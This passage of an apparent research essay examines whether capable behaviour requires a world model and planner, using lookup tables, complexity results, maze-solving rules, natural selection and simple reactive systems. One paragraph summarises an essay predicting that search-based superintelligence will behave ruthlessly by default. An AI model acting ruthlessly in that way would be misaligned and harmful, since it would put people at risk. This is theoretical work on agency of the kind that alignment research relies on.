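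Blockhead never predicts the result of a move or compares one move with another. Chapman says it has no world model and doesn't need one, because almost everything in such a model would be irrelevant. For example, which blocks are on top of a block makes no difference to digging it out. Blockhead's memory is mainly in the positions of the markers, and the original stack represents the goal.

The 152 gates leave out the visual system, so they are only part of the policy. In Chapman's program, the visual system read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulator instead of from an image. Ginsberg had already complained that Nils Nilsson solved the fruitcake problem only by inventing sensors for it. That complaint has less force against Chapman, whose marker operations are general-purpose except for the ability to read letters. Even with a realistic visual system, Blockhead would be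 far smaller than a table with 10⁵⁶ rows. A fairer objection is that the task is forgiving, since there is always room on the table and no move does lasting harm.

Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, instead presented universal plans as stored reactions to *classes* of situations, which use more space to save time. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished plans that specify an action in every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg had never claimed that it was impractical to prepare for all the reasonably likely situations. If the agent-like structure conjecture sets its performance threshold below perfection, a size limit that excludes the complete table may still admit a table of common cases that could reach the threshold.

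### Simple worlds with no compact policy

Chapman's reply leaves open whether every environment with simple rules has a compact policy. If they all did, a limit on circuit size would never rule out good performance, however complicated the task. Results in complexity theory suggest that some such environments have no compact policy, although most of these results depend on unproved assumptions.

The earliest of these is about universal plans that always take a shortest route to the goal. *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity* (Selman, 1994) showed that if such plans always had polynomial size, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes built on NP, and most complexity theorists expect its levels to be distinct. *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) extended the result to plans that reach the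 goal by any route. If the hierarchy does not collapse, universal plans cannot be both small and fast for every planning problem.

Their proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems. In a 3-SAT problem, one has to choose true or false for each of *n* variables so as to satisfy a list of clauses, each with three variables or their negations. For each *n*, Jonsson and colleagues construct a single environment with a single goal, and encode the list of clauses in the starting state. One kind of action fixes the value of a variable, and another marks a clause as satisfied. The robot can reach the goal exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and never needs more than 8*n*³ + 2*n* actions. A small and fast universal plan for this environment would therefore solve every puzzle with *n* variables in polynomial time. It would follow that NP problems have polynomial-size circuits, which is known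 to collapse the hierarchy. (A method for 3-SAT that was faster than exponential but still slower than polynomial would not affect the argument.)

A plan can be small or fast if it doesn't have to be both. Jonsson and colleagues describe a decision tree that finds the right action in a number of steps proportional to the number of facts in the environment, but has exponential size. They also describe a planner of constant size that works out a shortest plan, takes the first action and starts again. It needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time. A lookup table and a planner are thus at opposite ends of a trade-off between space and time, as Schoppers had said.

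Allender, Arora and colleagues proved in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (2002) that even approximately good policies can be impossible to write compactly. In each of their environments, the state consists of yes-or-no variables. The next value of each variable depends on the action, on chance and on a fixed number of other variables, so the environment has a short description. The policy sees the whole state, chooses between two actions, and gets a reward if one particular variable ends up true.

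These environments are games between Arthur, who can flip coins but has limited computing time, and Merlin, who has unlimited computing power and wants to convince Arthur of some claim. The policy plays Merlin, and its actions are the bits of his messages. The state is the content of Arthur's working memory. The reward comes only when Arthur accepts, so the expected reward is proportional to the probability that he does. Such games exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If a polynomial-size circuit could play Merlin even moderately well, another such circuit could solve the underlying problem by simulating the game many times and checking whether Arthur ever accepts.

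So if some problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-size circuits, some of these environments have no polynomial-size policy that earns even a polynomially small fraction of the best possible reward. This assumption is weaker than the one Selman and Jonsson's group used. Under the stronger assumption that Arthur can't settle every PSPACE problem by asking a constant number of questions, some environments have no polynomial-size policy that earns even an exponentially small fraction. Allender and colleagues contrast these environments, which have no such short policy, with the problem of colouring a map-like network in three colours, where a solution may be hard to find but is always short to write down.

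One result of this type needs no unproved assumption, because it covers only circuits of constant depth, for which mathematicians proved exponential lower bounds in the 1980s. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a broad class of environments whose rules fit into small constant-depth circuits, while the optimal Q-function needs exponentially large constant-depth circuits. The Q-function gives the total reward to expect from each action in each state, assuming the best choices afterwards. A policy only has to pick the best action, so it could be simpler than the Q-function. Deeper circuits for the Q-function might also be smaller.

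Other planning problems have policies that grow more slowly. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) sorts problems into three classes by how the width and depth of a feed-forward policy grow with the number of objects and the planning horizon, and gives explicit constructions.

In the environments of Allender and colleagues, a limit on circuit size excludes every good policy, including planners. A limit on description length works better if running time is unlimited. A planner fits within that limit because the environment has a short description and exhaustive search has a short program, while the full table is too long. This is probably the best case for the original proposal, but it isn't obvious that every short policy that works must be a planner. In the standard games for PSPACE problems, Merlin can calculate each message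 by summing a polynomial over exponentially many inputs, which takes a very long time but doesn't require comparing alternative messages.

### The argument from infeasibility

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) skip the considerations above in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* and argue that capable systems must model the world because giant lookup tables can't exist. They conclude that agency can't be purely quantum, since agents have to copy information to model the world and compare actions, and quantum mechanics forbids copying unknown states. A lookup table that did the same job without modelling would be a problem for this argument, so they try to rule it out.

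Their example is a person who decides each day whether to walk to campus or take the bus. A table that always gave the best answer would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays, timing and goals. They consider such a table infeasible in any complex setting. They infer that the system must instead encode facts such as "rain decreases the utility of walking", and so must contain a structure that predicts the outcome of each action, modelling the world "continuously on the fly".

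The premise about tables is sound for large environments, but the inference works only if a table and a model are the only options. Their own numbers provide an exception. Getting wet has a utility of −10 and exercise +5, so walking is worth −5 in the rain and +5 otherwise. If the chance of rain is *p*, walking has an expected utility of 5 − 10*p*. If the bus is worth 0, the rule "walk if the chance of rain is below 50%" makes the best choice for every value of *p*. This rule is far smaller than a table with a row for each forecast, and it contains no prediction about getting wet.

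A policy much smaller than the table has to exploit some regularity, because by the counting argument only a tiny fraction of functions have compact circuits. But the regularity can be in which action is best, as in the rule about rain, without the policy representing how the world works. Blockhead is a larger example. *From Hybrid Systems to Universal Plans via Domain Compilation* describes a less clear-cut one, in which a program converts the rules of an environment into a logical formula of a special form beforehand. The robot can then obtain an optimal plan of up to *n* steps in time proportional to the length of the formula. The formula holds information about the effects of actions, but it is debatable whether evaluating it counts as planning.

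Adlam and colleagues' better argument is about novelty. If an input has no row in the table, the table can only interpolate from similar inputs, whereas a model can predict how familiar factors will interact in a new combination. The rule about rain does fail in this way if the walker buys an umbrella. But this argument depends on how much the tasks vary and has little to do with the table's size. Adlam and colleagues also concede that the distinction is a matter of degree for classical systems, because modelling also relies on similarities to earlier cases.

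The random policy that Jonsson and colleagues study shows how little a size limit can guarantee. They consider environments in which some action can always undo the last one. At each step, the policy lists the states it could reach with one action, picks one at random and goes there. It has a world model of sorts, since it has to compute where each action leads, but it doesn't check whether a move brings the goal closer. If the goal is reachable, the policy almost certainly gets there in the end, even though deciding whether such a goal is reachable is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. The policy is short, needs little memory and chooses each action quickly, so it passes every limit in the table above. However, it may take a very large number of actions. With 20 yes-or-no facts and 40 possible actions, the expected number of steps is only guaranteed to be at most about 4 × 10¹³.

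## Does it count if the planning was done before the system was built?

The maze robot that follows a list contains no planner, but its builder made the list by running a robot that had one. Scott Garrabrant allowed for this when asking whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant argues that a giant lookup table is not directly a counterexample, because the only way to get one that acts like an agent may be to search for it with an agent-like architecture. A longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to our attention.

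The clause about attention deals with the trick of printing every possible table. A few lines of code can print all 4¹⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) tables for the 100-cell grid, and a person could write that code without knowing where the exit is. At least one of those tables leads from any cell to the exit by a shortest route, but somebody still has to say which one. Picking out one of 4¹⁰⁰ tables takes 200 bits, which is as long as the table itself, so the printing program doesn't reduce the information that somebody has to supply. Garrabrant suggests that it may take an agent to supply those 200 bits.

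Garrabrant compares the hoped-for theorem to the claim that correlation does imply causation. If two things are correlated and it isn't a coincidence, then one causes the other, they share a cause, or somebody picked the cases in a way that depended on both. Similarly, a close fit between a table and its maze needs an explanation, even if that explanation lies outside the table.

### Where did the table come from?

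Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, had already applied this reasoning to consciousness. The generalized anti-zombie principle (GAZP) implies that if you trace talk about consciousness back to its source, you generally find something conscious. A giant lookup table (GLUT) of everything a person would say in reply to anything looks like an exception. Yudkowsky treats such a table as a very improbable object and asks where the improbability came from.

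If somebody calculated the table from the specification of a human brain, the table is like a mobile phone, which produces talk about consciousness only because there is a person on the other end of the line. If a quantum device generated the table at random, that amounts to filling a huge bin with every possible table, and the source of the talk is whoever reached in and chose the sensible one. A philosopher might insist that the choice was pure luck. Yudkowsky replies that the source is now the philosopher, who picked that table out of all the ones the story could have been about. If it really did happen by luck, Yudkowsky thinks the table would not be conscious.

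A commenter asked whether consciousness depends on how a thing was made, even if the results are physically identical. The question is easier to answer for planning. A table recorded from a planner can be identical to one produced by chance, and neither contains a planner. The longer conjecture can treat the two tables differently only because it also covers how a table was produced.

### The odds against a lucky table

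Suppose that a table has *k* rows, that each row needs one particular action out of *m*, and that something fills in the rows independently and at random. The probability that every row is right is

> (1/*m*)ᵏ = *m*⁻ᵏ.

In a maze of 100 cells without loops, each of the 99 cells other than the exit has exactly one move that leads towards the exit. If the table has any other move for a cell, a robot that starts there never gets out, because it either pushes against a wall forever or goes the wrong way again each time it comes back. With *k* = 99 and *m* = 4, the probability is 4⁻⁹⁹, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶⁰. That is 1 in 2¹⁹⁸, and the 99 rows are also 198 bits long.

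The formula exaggerates the difficulty when more than one action will do. If the grid has no internal walls and the exit is in a corner, 81 cells have two moves that lie on a shortest route and 18 have only one. The chance that a random table always takes a shortest route is then 2⁻⁸¹ × 4⁻¹⁸, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁶. Tolerating mistakes also raises the chance of success. For the maze, the chance that at least 90 of the 99 rows are right is about 9 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But luck is still an extremely implausible explanation, and it is far less plausible for tables indexed by history. For the table that covers 100 binary observations, if only one of four actions were right in each row, the probability would be about 1 in 10 to the power 1.5 × 10³⁰.

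The clause about attention should be read strictly, because a loose reading makes the conjecture impossible to refute: any counterexample anyone mentions has come to our attention through an agent. We can use the same arithmetic to measure how much selecting the agent did. Someone who tests *N* random tables and reports the best one raises the chance of finding one that works by a factor of at most *N*. A trillion tests account for about 40 of the 198 bits for the maze, and someone who tries a single table and finds that it works has contributed none.

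So when a large table performs well, some process related to its environment almost certainly filled it in, but the calculation doesn't show that this process was a planner.

### A script and its programmer

In the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Alex Flint gives the example of a computer with an automated exploit. It is relevant here only because the script's effectiveness comes from what its programmer knew. Adam Jermyn objected that a patch would stop the script, whereas an agent with a model and a planner could look for another flaw.

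Eigil Rischel replied that the vast majority of states a computer could start in don't include such a script. One is likely only if we count the programmer as part of the system, and the programmer has a world model.

Flint answered that the programmer has to meet the same standard. Very few ways of arranging carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen atoms produce a person who wants to take over the internet. A script is also much simpler than a person, so it is more likely to form "from the void".

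Whether a table is more likely to come from a planner or from chance depends on how competent it is. Suppose chance writes programs one random bit at a time, so that a particular program of *L* bits has probability 2⁻ᴸ. The 200-bit grid table is then 2⁷⁹⁸⁰⁰ times as likely as the 80,000-bit planner of the previous section. With four actions, each row takes two bits, so a table remains more likely than that planner until it has 40,000 rows. Flint is therefore right about small tables. Beyond 40,000 rows, the planner is more likely, and so is the slightly longer program that runs the planner on every history and writes out the table. A table with many more rows than that is therefore much more likely to come from a short program than from chance filling in every row. This supports Garrabrant for large tables if the short program is a planner, but it could instead be something like the rule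 about walking when the chance of rain is below 50%.

In practice, programmers write scripts, and natural selection produced the programmers, so tracing a script's improbability back to its source leads to natural selection. The same is true of the pathogen that Flint suggested. Evolution alone produces a wild pathogen. Flint noted that one might say a consequentialist (something that chooses its actions by their expected results) must have built the pathogen, but that would be true only of one made in a laboratory.

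### Natural selection as the hard case

Flint's last example is an animal species that spreads from its original home and changes the places it colonises. If the "system" is all the generations that selection acted on, and the individual animals are like messages or missiles it sends out, then the system has a slow but fairly robust way of controlling distant things. Jermyn found this example the most confusing. Natural selection has a world model of a sort, because DNA is adapted to the world, and an extremely short-sighted kind of planning. But Jermyn thought this description needed enough caveats to suggest that "world model" and "planning" may be the wrong concepts, and Flint agreed.

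The loopless maze shows how selection can beat the odds without a planner. Start with a random table and repeat these steps:

1. Pick one of the 99 rows at random and change it to a different move, also at random.
2. Run the robot from every cell and count the starting cells from which it reaches the exit.
3. Undo the change if the count has fallen.

While any cells still fail, at least one of them is next to the exit or to a cell that succeeds, so correcting that one cell's row is enough to make it succeed. Each change has a 1 in 297 chance of making that correction (99 rows times three other moves), which raises the number of cells that succeed by at least one. That number has to rise at most 99 times, so the expected number of changes is at most 99 × 297 = 29,403. Blind guessing would need about 4 × 10⁵⁹ tables.

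This procedure has a goal of sorts and generates candidates, but it never predicts anything, because it finds out what a change does by trying it in the maze. Somebody has to set the procedure up, and that person may well plan, but nobody set up natural selection. The commenter JulianMorrison raised this objection to Yudkowsky, pointing out that the origin of life was something like a working table found by luck. The lucky part was comparatively small and evolution produced the rest, so no mind is needed in the history if there is an optimiser or enough time for luck.

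An ant colony is a harder case for the longer conjecture than a giant table. The colony finds food and defends its nest, arguably without containing anything that models the world and plans, and natural selection produced it. Either the colony is a counterexample, or natural selection has to count as agent-like architecture.

*There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, a LessWrong post, argues that natural selection isn't an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition, which requires an optimiser to search internally for options that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Nature contains no explicit representation of fitness, and an organism's fitness depends on which other organisms are around. For example, the throat colours of side-blotched lizards shift in a repeating cycle instead of settling on the best one.

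One commenter replied that it makes no difference whether the objective is explicit. If a program starts from a suitable value of *y* and repeatedly replaces *y* with *y*(1.5 − *xy*²/2), *y* approaches 1/√*x*, although no line of the program measures how far off it is. The commenter also asked about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that trained against itself and so faced an opponent that kept changing. The post's author conceded that AlphaZero's training must count as optimisation under any reasonable definition, and became much less confident.

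The reply seems right to me only as far as optimisation goes, and the conjecture asks for more than that.

Natural selection can improve organisms without storing any prediction of what follows from an action. In Flint's example, a central computer sends out robots with simple policies, and each day it deploys more robots like the ones that collected the most of some resource. Any world model or planning process here is spread across the computer, the robots and their surroundings. The computer could also use video from the robots to train a predictor of how well any given policy will do, then search for policies predicted to do well. It would then clearly have both a world model and a planner, but they would have been added to speed up a process that already worked. A theorem about causal histories would probably need a limit on the number of trials, just as a theorem about systems needs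 a limit on size.

### What the longer version gives up

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition similar to the causal-history version. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. If a heater is rewired so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most policies that come from reinforcement learning (training by reward), since a frozen policy doesn't adapt but retraining would have produced a different one.

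Their example of a mouse shows why the timing matters. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. Because of some ice, it ends up where it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the cheese moves, so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, a mouse that learns about the change goes left and still finds it with probability 0.7. A mouse that follows a one-row table with the entry "right" now finds it with probability 0.3. If the cheese had moved before somebody wrote the table, the entry would have been "left".

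This definition handles natural selection easily, because different surroundings would have produced different animals. But it requires only that the policy would have adapted. The trial-and-error procedure for the maze also meets this requirement, without a world model or a planner, so satisfying the definition doesn't establish the kind of structure the conjecture is about.

Yudkowsky's comparison with a phone obscures Block's distinction between relaying a person's replies and storing them in advance. A two-way radio passes each question to a person who hears it and thinks up a reply. The programmers of Block's conversation machine never hear the judge's questions, and can influence the conversation only through what they stored beforehand. Unlike a person on a phone, they can't respond to a surprise, because they finished planning before the conversation began.

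A system designed by an agent can also be an agent itself. Engineers designed both maze robots, but only one of the robots plans. Block considers the objection that, by the same argument, any intelligent machine would only display its programmers' intelligence. He replies that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems has intelligence of its own, even though people gave it those mechanisms, just as children's intelligence is their own and not their parents'.

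For manufactured things, then, the longer conjecture is almost automatically true. Even a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle, has a designer in its history. But Altair and colleagues present the problem as a top-down counterpart to research that works out what a machine-learning model does from its internal parts. If the required structure can be in the training process instead, good performance no longer shows that the trained model itself has some minimum amount of structure, as Dovetail hoped it would.

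*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), an essay about artificial superintelligence, shows why that loss matters. It argues that an AI choosing actions at random would be astronomically unlikely to run innovative companies for years, so an AI that could do this must work some other way. The essay accepts only two explanations as workable in practice. Either the AI searches for actions that bring about what it wants, or it has learned to imitate skilled humans, much as a distilled policy imitates a planner. The essay expects ruthless behaviour by default from the first kind of AI but not from the second. The longer conjecture is satisfied in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

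## When does a simple reactive rule do as well as a planner?

A robot that gets through a maze by keeping its left hand on the wall avoids the main objections to lookup tables, because its rule is short enough to pass almost any size limit and can be written without running a planner. If no maze has loops and the score depends only on whether the robot eventually reaches the end, it gets full marks. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* uses this example to explain why the environment class should be diverse.

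### Following the wall

To follow the left-hand wall, the maze robot tries left, straight ahead, right and back, in that order, and takes the first open way. It only has to remember which way it is facing. Written as a table, the rule has a 2-bit row for each combination of 16 wall patterns and four headings, which makes 64 rows, or 128 bits. This table works in every loop-free maze of any size, while the earlier table for a 100-cell grid took 200 bits and worked in one maze.

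A loop-free maze of *N* cells has exactly *N* − 1 passages between neighbouring cells. When the robot enters a side branch, it can only leave the way it came in, because a second way out would make a loop. So it walks round the whole branch, comes out and takes the next opening. It crosses each passage at most once in each direction before it has visited every cell, so it needs at most 2(*N* − 1) moves, or 198 for 100 cells. The maze screensaver in old versions of Microsoft Windows used the right-hand version of the rule, which always worked because the program generated only loop-free mazes.

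A planner with a map of the 100 cells never needs more than 99 moves, and it sometimes needs far fewer than the wall-follower. Suppose the maze is a straight corridor with the exit in the last cell at the west end, and the robot starts one cell away, facing east. The planner reaches the exit in one move. The wall-follower walks 98 cells to the far end, 98 back and one more to the exit, for a total of 197 moves.

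But the planner has this advantage only because it knows where the exit is. Suppose it knows the layout but has to search for the exit, which turns out to be in the last cell it visits, *d* moves from the start. It must cross every passage twice except those on the direct route to that cell, so it needs at least 2(*N* − 1) − *d* moves. If no cell is more than 20 moves from the start, that is at least 178 moves, compared with at most 197 for the wall-follower. Planning may therefore save very few moves in the worst case if the robot runs a loop-free maze only once. It saves many more on a second run. Small robots in the Micromouse competition, which race to the centre of a 16-by-16 maze, typically map it first and then run the best route as fast as they can.

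The rule can fail even in a tiny maze if the maze contains a loop. Take a 3-by-3 grid with the goal in the centre. The eight outer cells form a ring, and one gap leads from the top middle cell into the centre. A robot going clockwise has the outer wall on its left. At the gap, the way ahead is open, so under the rule the robot goes straight instead of turning right. It passes the gap every eight moves without entering. If it were going anticlockwise, it would turn left into the centre on its first lap.

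### Adding a counter

Wall-following can also fail when the exit is in the outer wall, because a robot that starts with its hand on a detached block of wall will circle that block forever. In *Turtle Geometry*, Abelson and diSessa (1980) first try an obvious repair. The robot walks in a fixed direction, called north, until it hits an obstacle. It follows the obstacle until it faces north again, then walks north as before. This gets the robot round many obstacles, but a hooked wall can trap it, because it heads north too early and hits another part of the same wall.

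John Pledge, a 12-year-old from Exeter in England, found a version that works:

1. Walk north until there is an obstacle in the way.
2. Turn left until the obstacle is on the right.
3. Follow it, keeping a running total of all turns, including the one in step 2, until the total is exactly zero.
4. Go back to step 1.

A robot that has turned through a full 360° faces north but keeps following the wall, because its turns don't add up to zero.

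Abelson and diSessa prove that this always gets the robot out of a finite maze if there is a way out. The robot's next move depends only on its position, its heading and its total. Only finitely many combinations of these matter, so a robot that never escapes must eventually repeat one and go round the same loop forever. Suppose the loop includes some walking north and some wall-following. Walking north involves no turning, and each completed stretch of wall-following adds up to zero, so the total for the whole loop is zero. But they show that such a loop can be deformed, without changing the total, into a closed path that never crosses itself. A path like that always turns through 360° in one direction or the other, so a loop of this kind is impossible. The robot must therefore be following a single wall that encloses it, in which case there is no way out. Klein and Kamphans (2011), in *Pledge's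 Algorithm*, likewise describe the algorithm as a way out of any planar labyrinth for a robot whose only tool is a compass.

The robot stores only one number, its total turning in quarter-turns. A 20-by-20 grid has at most 840 pieces of wall, including the outer ones. If we allow a half-turn for each side of each piece, the total stays below 3,360, so 12 bits are enough to store it, while a map of the internal walls would take 760 bits. The robot can also work out its heading from the total. But the total doesn't contain enough information to predict where a move will lead, so it isn't a world model.

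Pledge's rule only works for getting out of a maze. In the 3-by-3 ring, the robot follows the outer wall forever while its total grows. A robot that can draw on the floor can do better with a rule from Charles Trémaux, a 19th-century French engineer. The robot marks the entrance of each passage whenever it goes through. At a junction where no other entrance has a mark, it picks any of the unmarked ones. Otherwise it turns back the way it came, unless that entrance has two marks, in which case it takes the entrance with the fewest. It walks each passage at most twice, so in a maze with *m* passages it finds the goal within 2*m* moves, even if the maze has loops. This is a less clear-cut counterexample, because the marks amount to a partial map. When the robot reaches the goal, the entrances with exactly one mark show a way back to the start.

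### Reaching every cell of every maze

A more varied environment class excludes the wall-follower, but variety alone can't exclude every simple policy. Consider a robot that chooses at random among the open sides of its square at each step. In a connected maze with *n* cells and *m* passages, it visits every cell in an expected time of at most

> 2*m*(*n* − 1) steps.

Romas Aleliunas and colleagues proved this in 1979. *Random walks with the minimum degree local rule have O(n^2) cover time* (2016) credits them with the spanning-tree argument behind it, which goes roughly as follows:

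- In the long run, the robot crosses all passages equally often in both directions. There are 2*m* combinations of passage and direction, so a particular crossing, say from cell B to its neighbour A, happens once every 2*m* steps on average.
- Just after this crossing the robot is at A, and before it can repeat the crossing it has to reach B again. A round trip from A to B and back therefore takes at most 2*m* steps on average.
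- Choose *n* − 1 passages that connect all the cells without forming a loop (a spanning tree). A tour along each of these passages and back visits every cell, and it consists of *n* − 1 round trips between neighbours.

For a loop-free maze of 100 cells, the limit is 2 × 99 × 99 = 19,602 steps. Some mazes come fairly close to it. In a 100-cell corridor, a random walker takes 99², or 9,801, steps on average to go from one end to the other, which is half the limit.

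A robot can even explore a whole maze without sensors by following a universal traversal sequence, which is a fixed list of directions that leads through every cell of any connected maze of a given size, from any starting point. Reingold (2004) notes in *Undirected ST-Connectivity in Log-Space* that Aleliunas and colleagues proved that such lists exist with length polynomial in the size of the maze, and that almost any list of the right length works.

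In *The Simultaneous Maze Solving Problems*, Nusser (2016) looked for the shortest list of moves that solves every solvable maze of a given size. Each maze is a grid with some squares blocked, and solving it means getting from the top left corner to the bottom right. A move into a blocked square or off the edge has no effect. There are 51 solvable 3-by-3 mazes, and these 11 moves solve all of them: down, right, down, down, right, up, up, right, right, down, down. A planner with a map would need four moves in each. For the 3,828 solvable 4-by-4 mazes, Nusser found a list of 29 moves and proved that no list of fewer than 26 would work. At 2 bits per move, the 29-move list takes 58 bits.

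For larger grids, Nusser adapts the argument of Aleliunas and colleagues to show that a list of moves that works in every maze exists, without finding it. In a 10-by-10 maze, 79,200 random moves have at least an even chance of reaching the goal from any square connected to it. A random list made of 101 blocks of that length therefore fails in any given maze with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰¹. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰ mazes, so the expected number in which a random list fails is at most one half. If every list failed in some maze, this number would be at least one, so some list of 7,999,200 moves works in all of them.

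Reingold showed that a robot doesn't need to store a long list of this kind if each instruction is relative to the passage it has just come through, such as "take the second opening round from the one you came in by". A deterministic procedure can calculate these instructions using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells, so doubling the size of the maze adds a fixed number of bits. The procedure works in every connected maze and doesn't need a map.

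If the score depends only on whether the robot *ever* reaches the exit, these policies do as well as any planner, and adding more mazes makes no difference. To distinguish them from a planner, the score must also depend on speed. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the random walker has only about a 1 in 300 chance of getting from one end of the 100-cell corridor to the other. The wall-follower still meets that limit in every loop-free maze of 100 cells, so the test needs varied mazes as well as a speed requirement.

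### The bomb and the black hole

A fixed list of moves does the same thing wherever it is, like the nuclear bomb that Alex Flint suggested as a possible counterexample in the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. In the same comments, Shmi proposed a black hole, which pulls distant objects into a small part of their state space. It can hardly contain a world model and a search process, because it is almost entirely vacuum.

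Eigil Rischel's objection about high-entropy states may apply to the black hole as well as the bomb, because physicists believe a black hole has more entropy than anything else of the same size. Adam Jermyn's condition, that the actions must depend on the starting situation, excludes both. Another commenter, tailcalled, described the bomb as flooding an area with energy, and suggested that a system can optimise something only if it has enough energy to control it. Flint agreed that a purely algorithmic account of optimisation leaves out something about physical optimisers.

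One way to apply Jermyn's condition is to record a system's actions in one situation and replay them in another. This makes no difference to a bomb, a black hole or Nusser's list of 29 moves, but a wall-follower replaying its recorded moves in a different maze will usually run into walls. The condition is principled, because something that acts identically everywhere isn't steering in the ordinary sense. When Nusser's list works, the path changes from maze to maze because the walls block different moves. But the condition removes only the crudest counterexamples, since the wall-follower and the Pledge robot both satisfy it.

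### Simple rules outside mazes

The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by chemotaxis, which John Wentworth describes in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. The cell keeps swimming if the concentration of sugar is rising, but if it is falling, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. A single reading would be too noisy at that scale, so the cell tracks the trend over time. Its sensor's signal drifts back to a baseline when the concentration is steady, so the signal reflects recent changes. Bacteria in a tray soon gather around a sugar cube dropped into it.

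Wentworth observes that biologists describe the cell as keeping an internal model of the world and making decisions, but they model it as a simple dynamical system with some feedback. He would like a way to get from one description to the other. The sensor isn't a world model by the definition used so far, because it records whether conditions have been improving but doesn't predict what would happen if the cell swam in a different direction.

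The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's example of a simple rule is the gaze heuristic for catching a ball. Once the ball is high in the air, the fielder watches it and runs to keep the angle of gaze constant. If the ball is at height *h* and a horizontal distance *d* away, a constant angle means that *h*/*d* is constant, so *d* must reach zero when *h* does. At 45°, a ball 20 metres up is 20 metres away, and a ball 1 metre up is 1 metre away. A fielder who can run fast enough therefore meets the ball without calculating where it will land. The fielder can ignore wind and spin except as they affect the angle.

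A thermostat is simpler still, since it only turns the heating on below one temperature and off above another.

Rodney Brooks built robots on similar principles at MIT. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) describes one called Herbert, which went round offices collecting empty drink cans. Its hand closed whenever something broke a light beam between its fingers, and its arm pulled back whenever the hand closed. No central program controlled when the arm picked up a can. If a person put a can in Herbert's hand, the arm pulled back just as it did when Herbert found one on a desk. Brooks argued that "the world is its own best model", because a robot can look at the world again instead of consulting a stored description.

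Ian Horswill, also at MIT, worked out what a robot like this depends on. In *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* (1995), Horswill starts with a general-purpose mechanism and replaces its parts with ones that need less computation. Each replacement comes with a "habitat constraint", a condition on the environment under which the simpler part produces the same behaviour. His robot Polly, which gave tours of the laboratory, had to avoid obstacles using a camera. A general vision system would estimate the distance of everything in view, but Polly could rely on two facts about the laboratory. The carpet was plain, so any edge in the image of the floor could count as an obstacle. Obstacles stood on the floor, so the lower an obstacle's base appeared in the image, the closer it was. Polly could therefore steer without building a three-dimensional model of the corridor.

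Horswill's method for showing that a reactive rule does as well as a planner is to state constraints on the environment and prove that the two behave equivalently in every environment that satisfies them. For the wall-follower, the constraint is that the maze has no loops, provided that all that matters is reaching the destination.

### What makes an environment benign

These examples have several conditions in common. Call an environment *benign* for a task if:

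- what the system can sense at the moment is a good guide to which action will help;
- the system can undo its mistakes;
- the same action keeps having the same kind of effect;
- nothing in the environment is working against the system.

A reactive rule can fail without good local signals. If a barrier separates a bacterium from sugar and a little sugar seeps through, the bacterium may get stuck at the nearest point of the barrier, because the way round starts by going down the gradient. A thermostat has similar trouble when heat arrives late. If the heating warms a room by 2 degrees an hour but each bit of heat takes two hours to arrive, the room will overshoot by 4 degrees after the thermostat switches the heating off, because the current temperature doesn't show how much heat is on its way.

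Reversible actions make random search practical. Every passage in the mazes above works in both directions. Now suppose there are 50 rooms in a row, each with two identical doors. One door leads to the next room and the other drops the robot back to the first. A robot that chooses at random needs 50 correct choices in a row, which takes 2⁵¹ − 2, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, choices on average. If the wrong door destroys the robot, it has about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of getting through. A planner that knows which doors are right needs 50 moves. But if the right door is always green, a robot that goes through green doors also needs only 50. Irreversible actions do little harm when the signals are good enough, so the conditions can partly make up for one another.

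When the rules change, the regularity the policy relied on may no longer exist. If the laboratory had laid a patterned carpet, Polly would have detected obstacles everywhere. If someone knocks a hole in a wall of a loop-free maze, this creates a loop, and the wall-follower may never reach its goal. A small addition can deal with a change that the builder expects. For example, a thermostat could check whether the room warms up after it turns the heating on, and reverse its output if the room gets colder. Each addition covers one kind of change, so a builder who can't list the changes in advance needs something more general.

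An opponent can look for the changes that do the most damage to a reactive rule. Someone who knows that a robot follows the left-hand wall can trap it in a loop, and someone who knows how *E. coli* feeds can bait a trap with sugar. Thane Ruthenis's thermostat faces this kind of opponent, because it has to hold its temperature against a hostile civilisation. In the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Ruthenis argues that to control something distant, a system has to predict everything else that will affect it and counteract those effects in advance. But Ruthenis allows that simple heuristics will be enough if the target is isolated from most of the world, for instance behind an event horizon, because they only have to deal with the few remaining influences. A theorem that infers agent-like structure from behaviour therefore has to require that the target is exposed to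 powerful and varied disturbances. The variety is needed because a thermostat with a larger heater could cope with a stronger but otherwise ordinary draught.

### What hidden state requires

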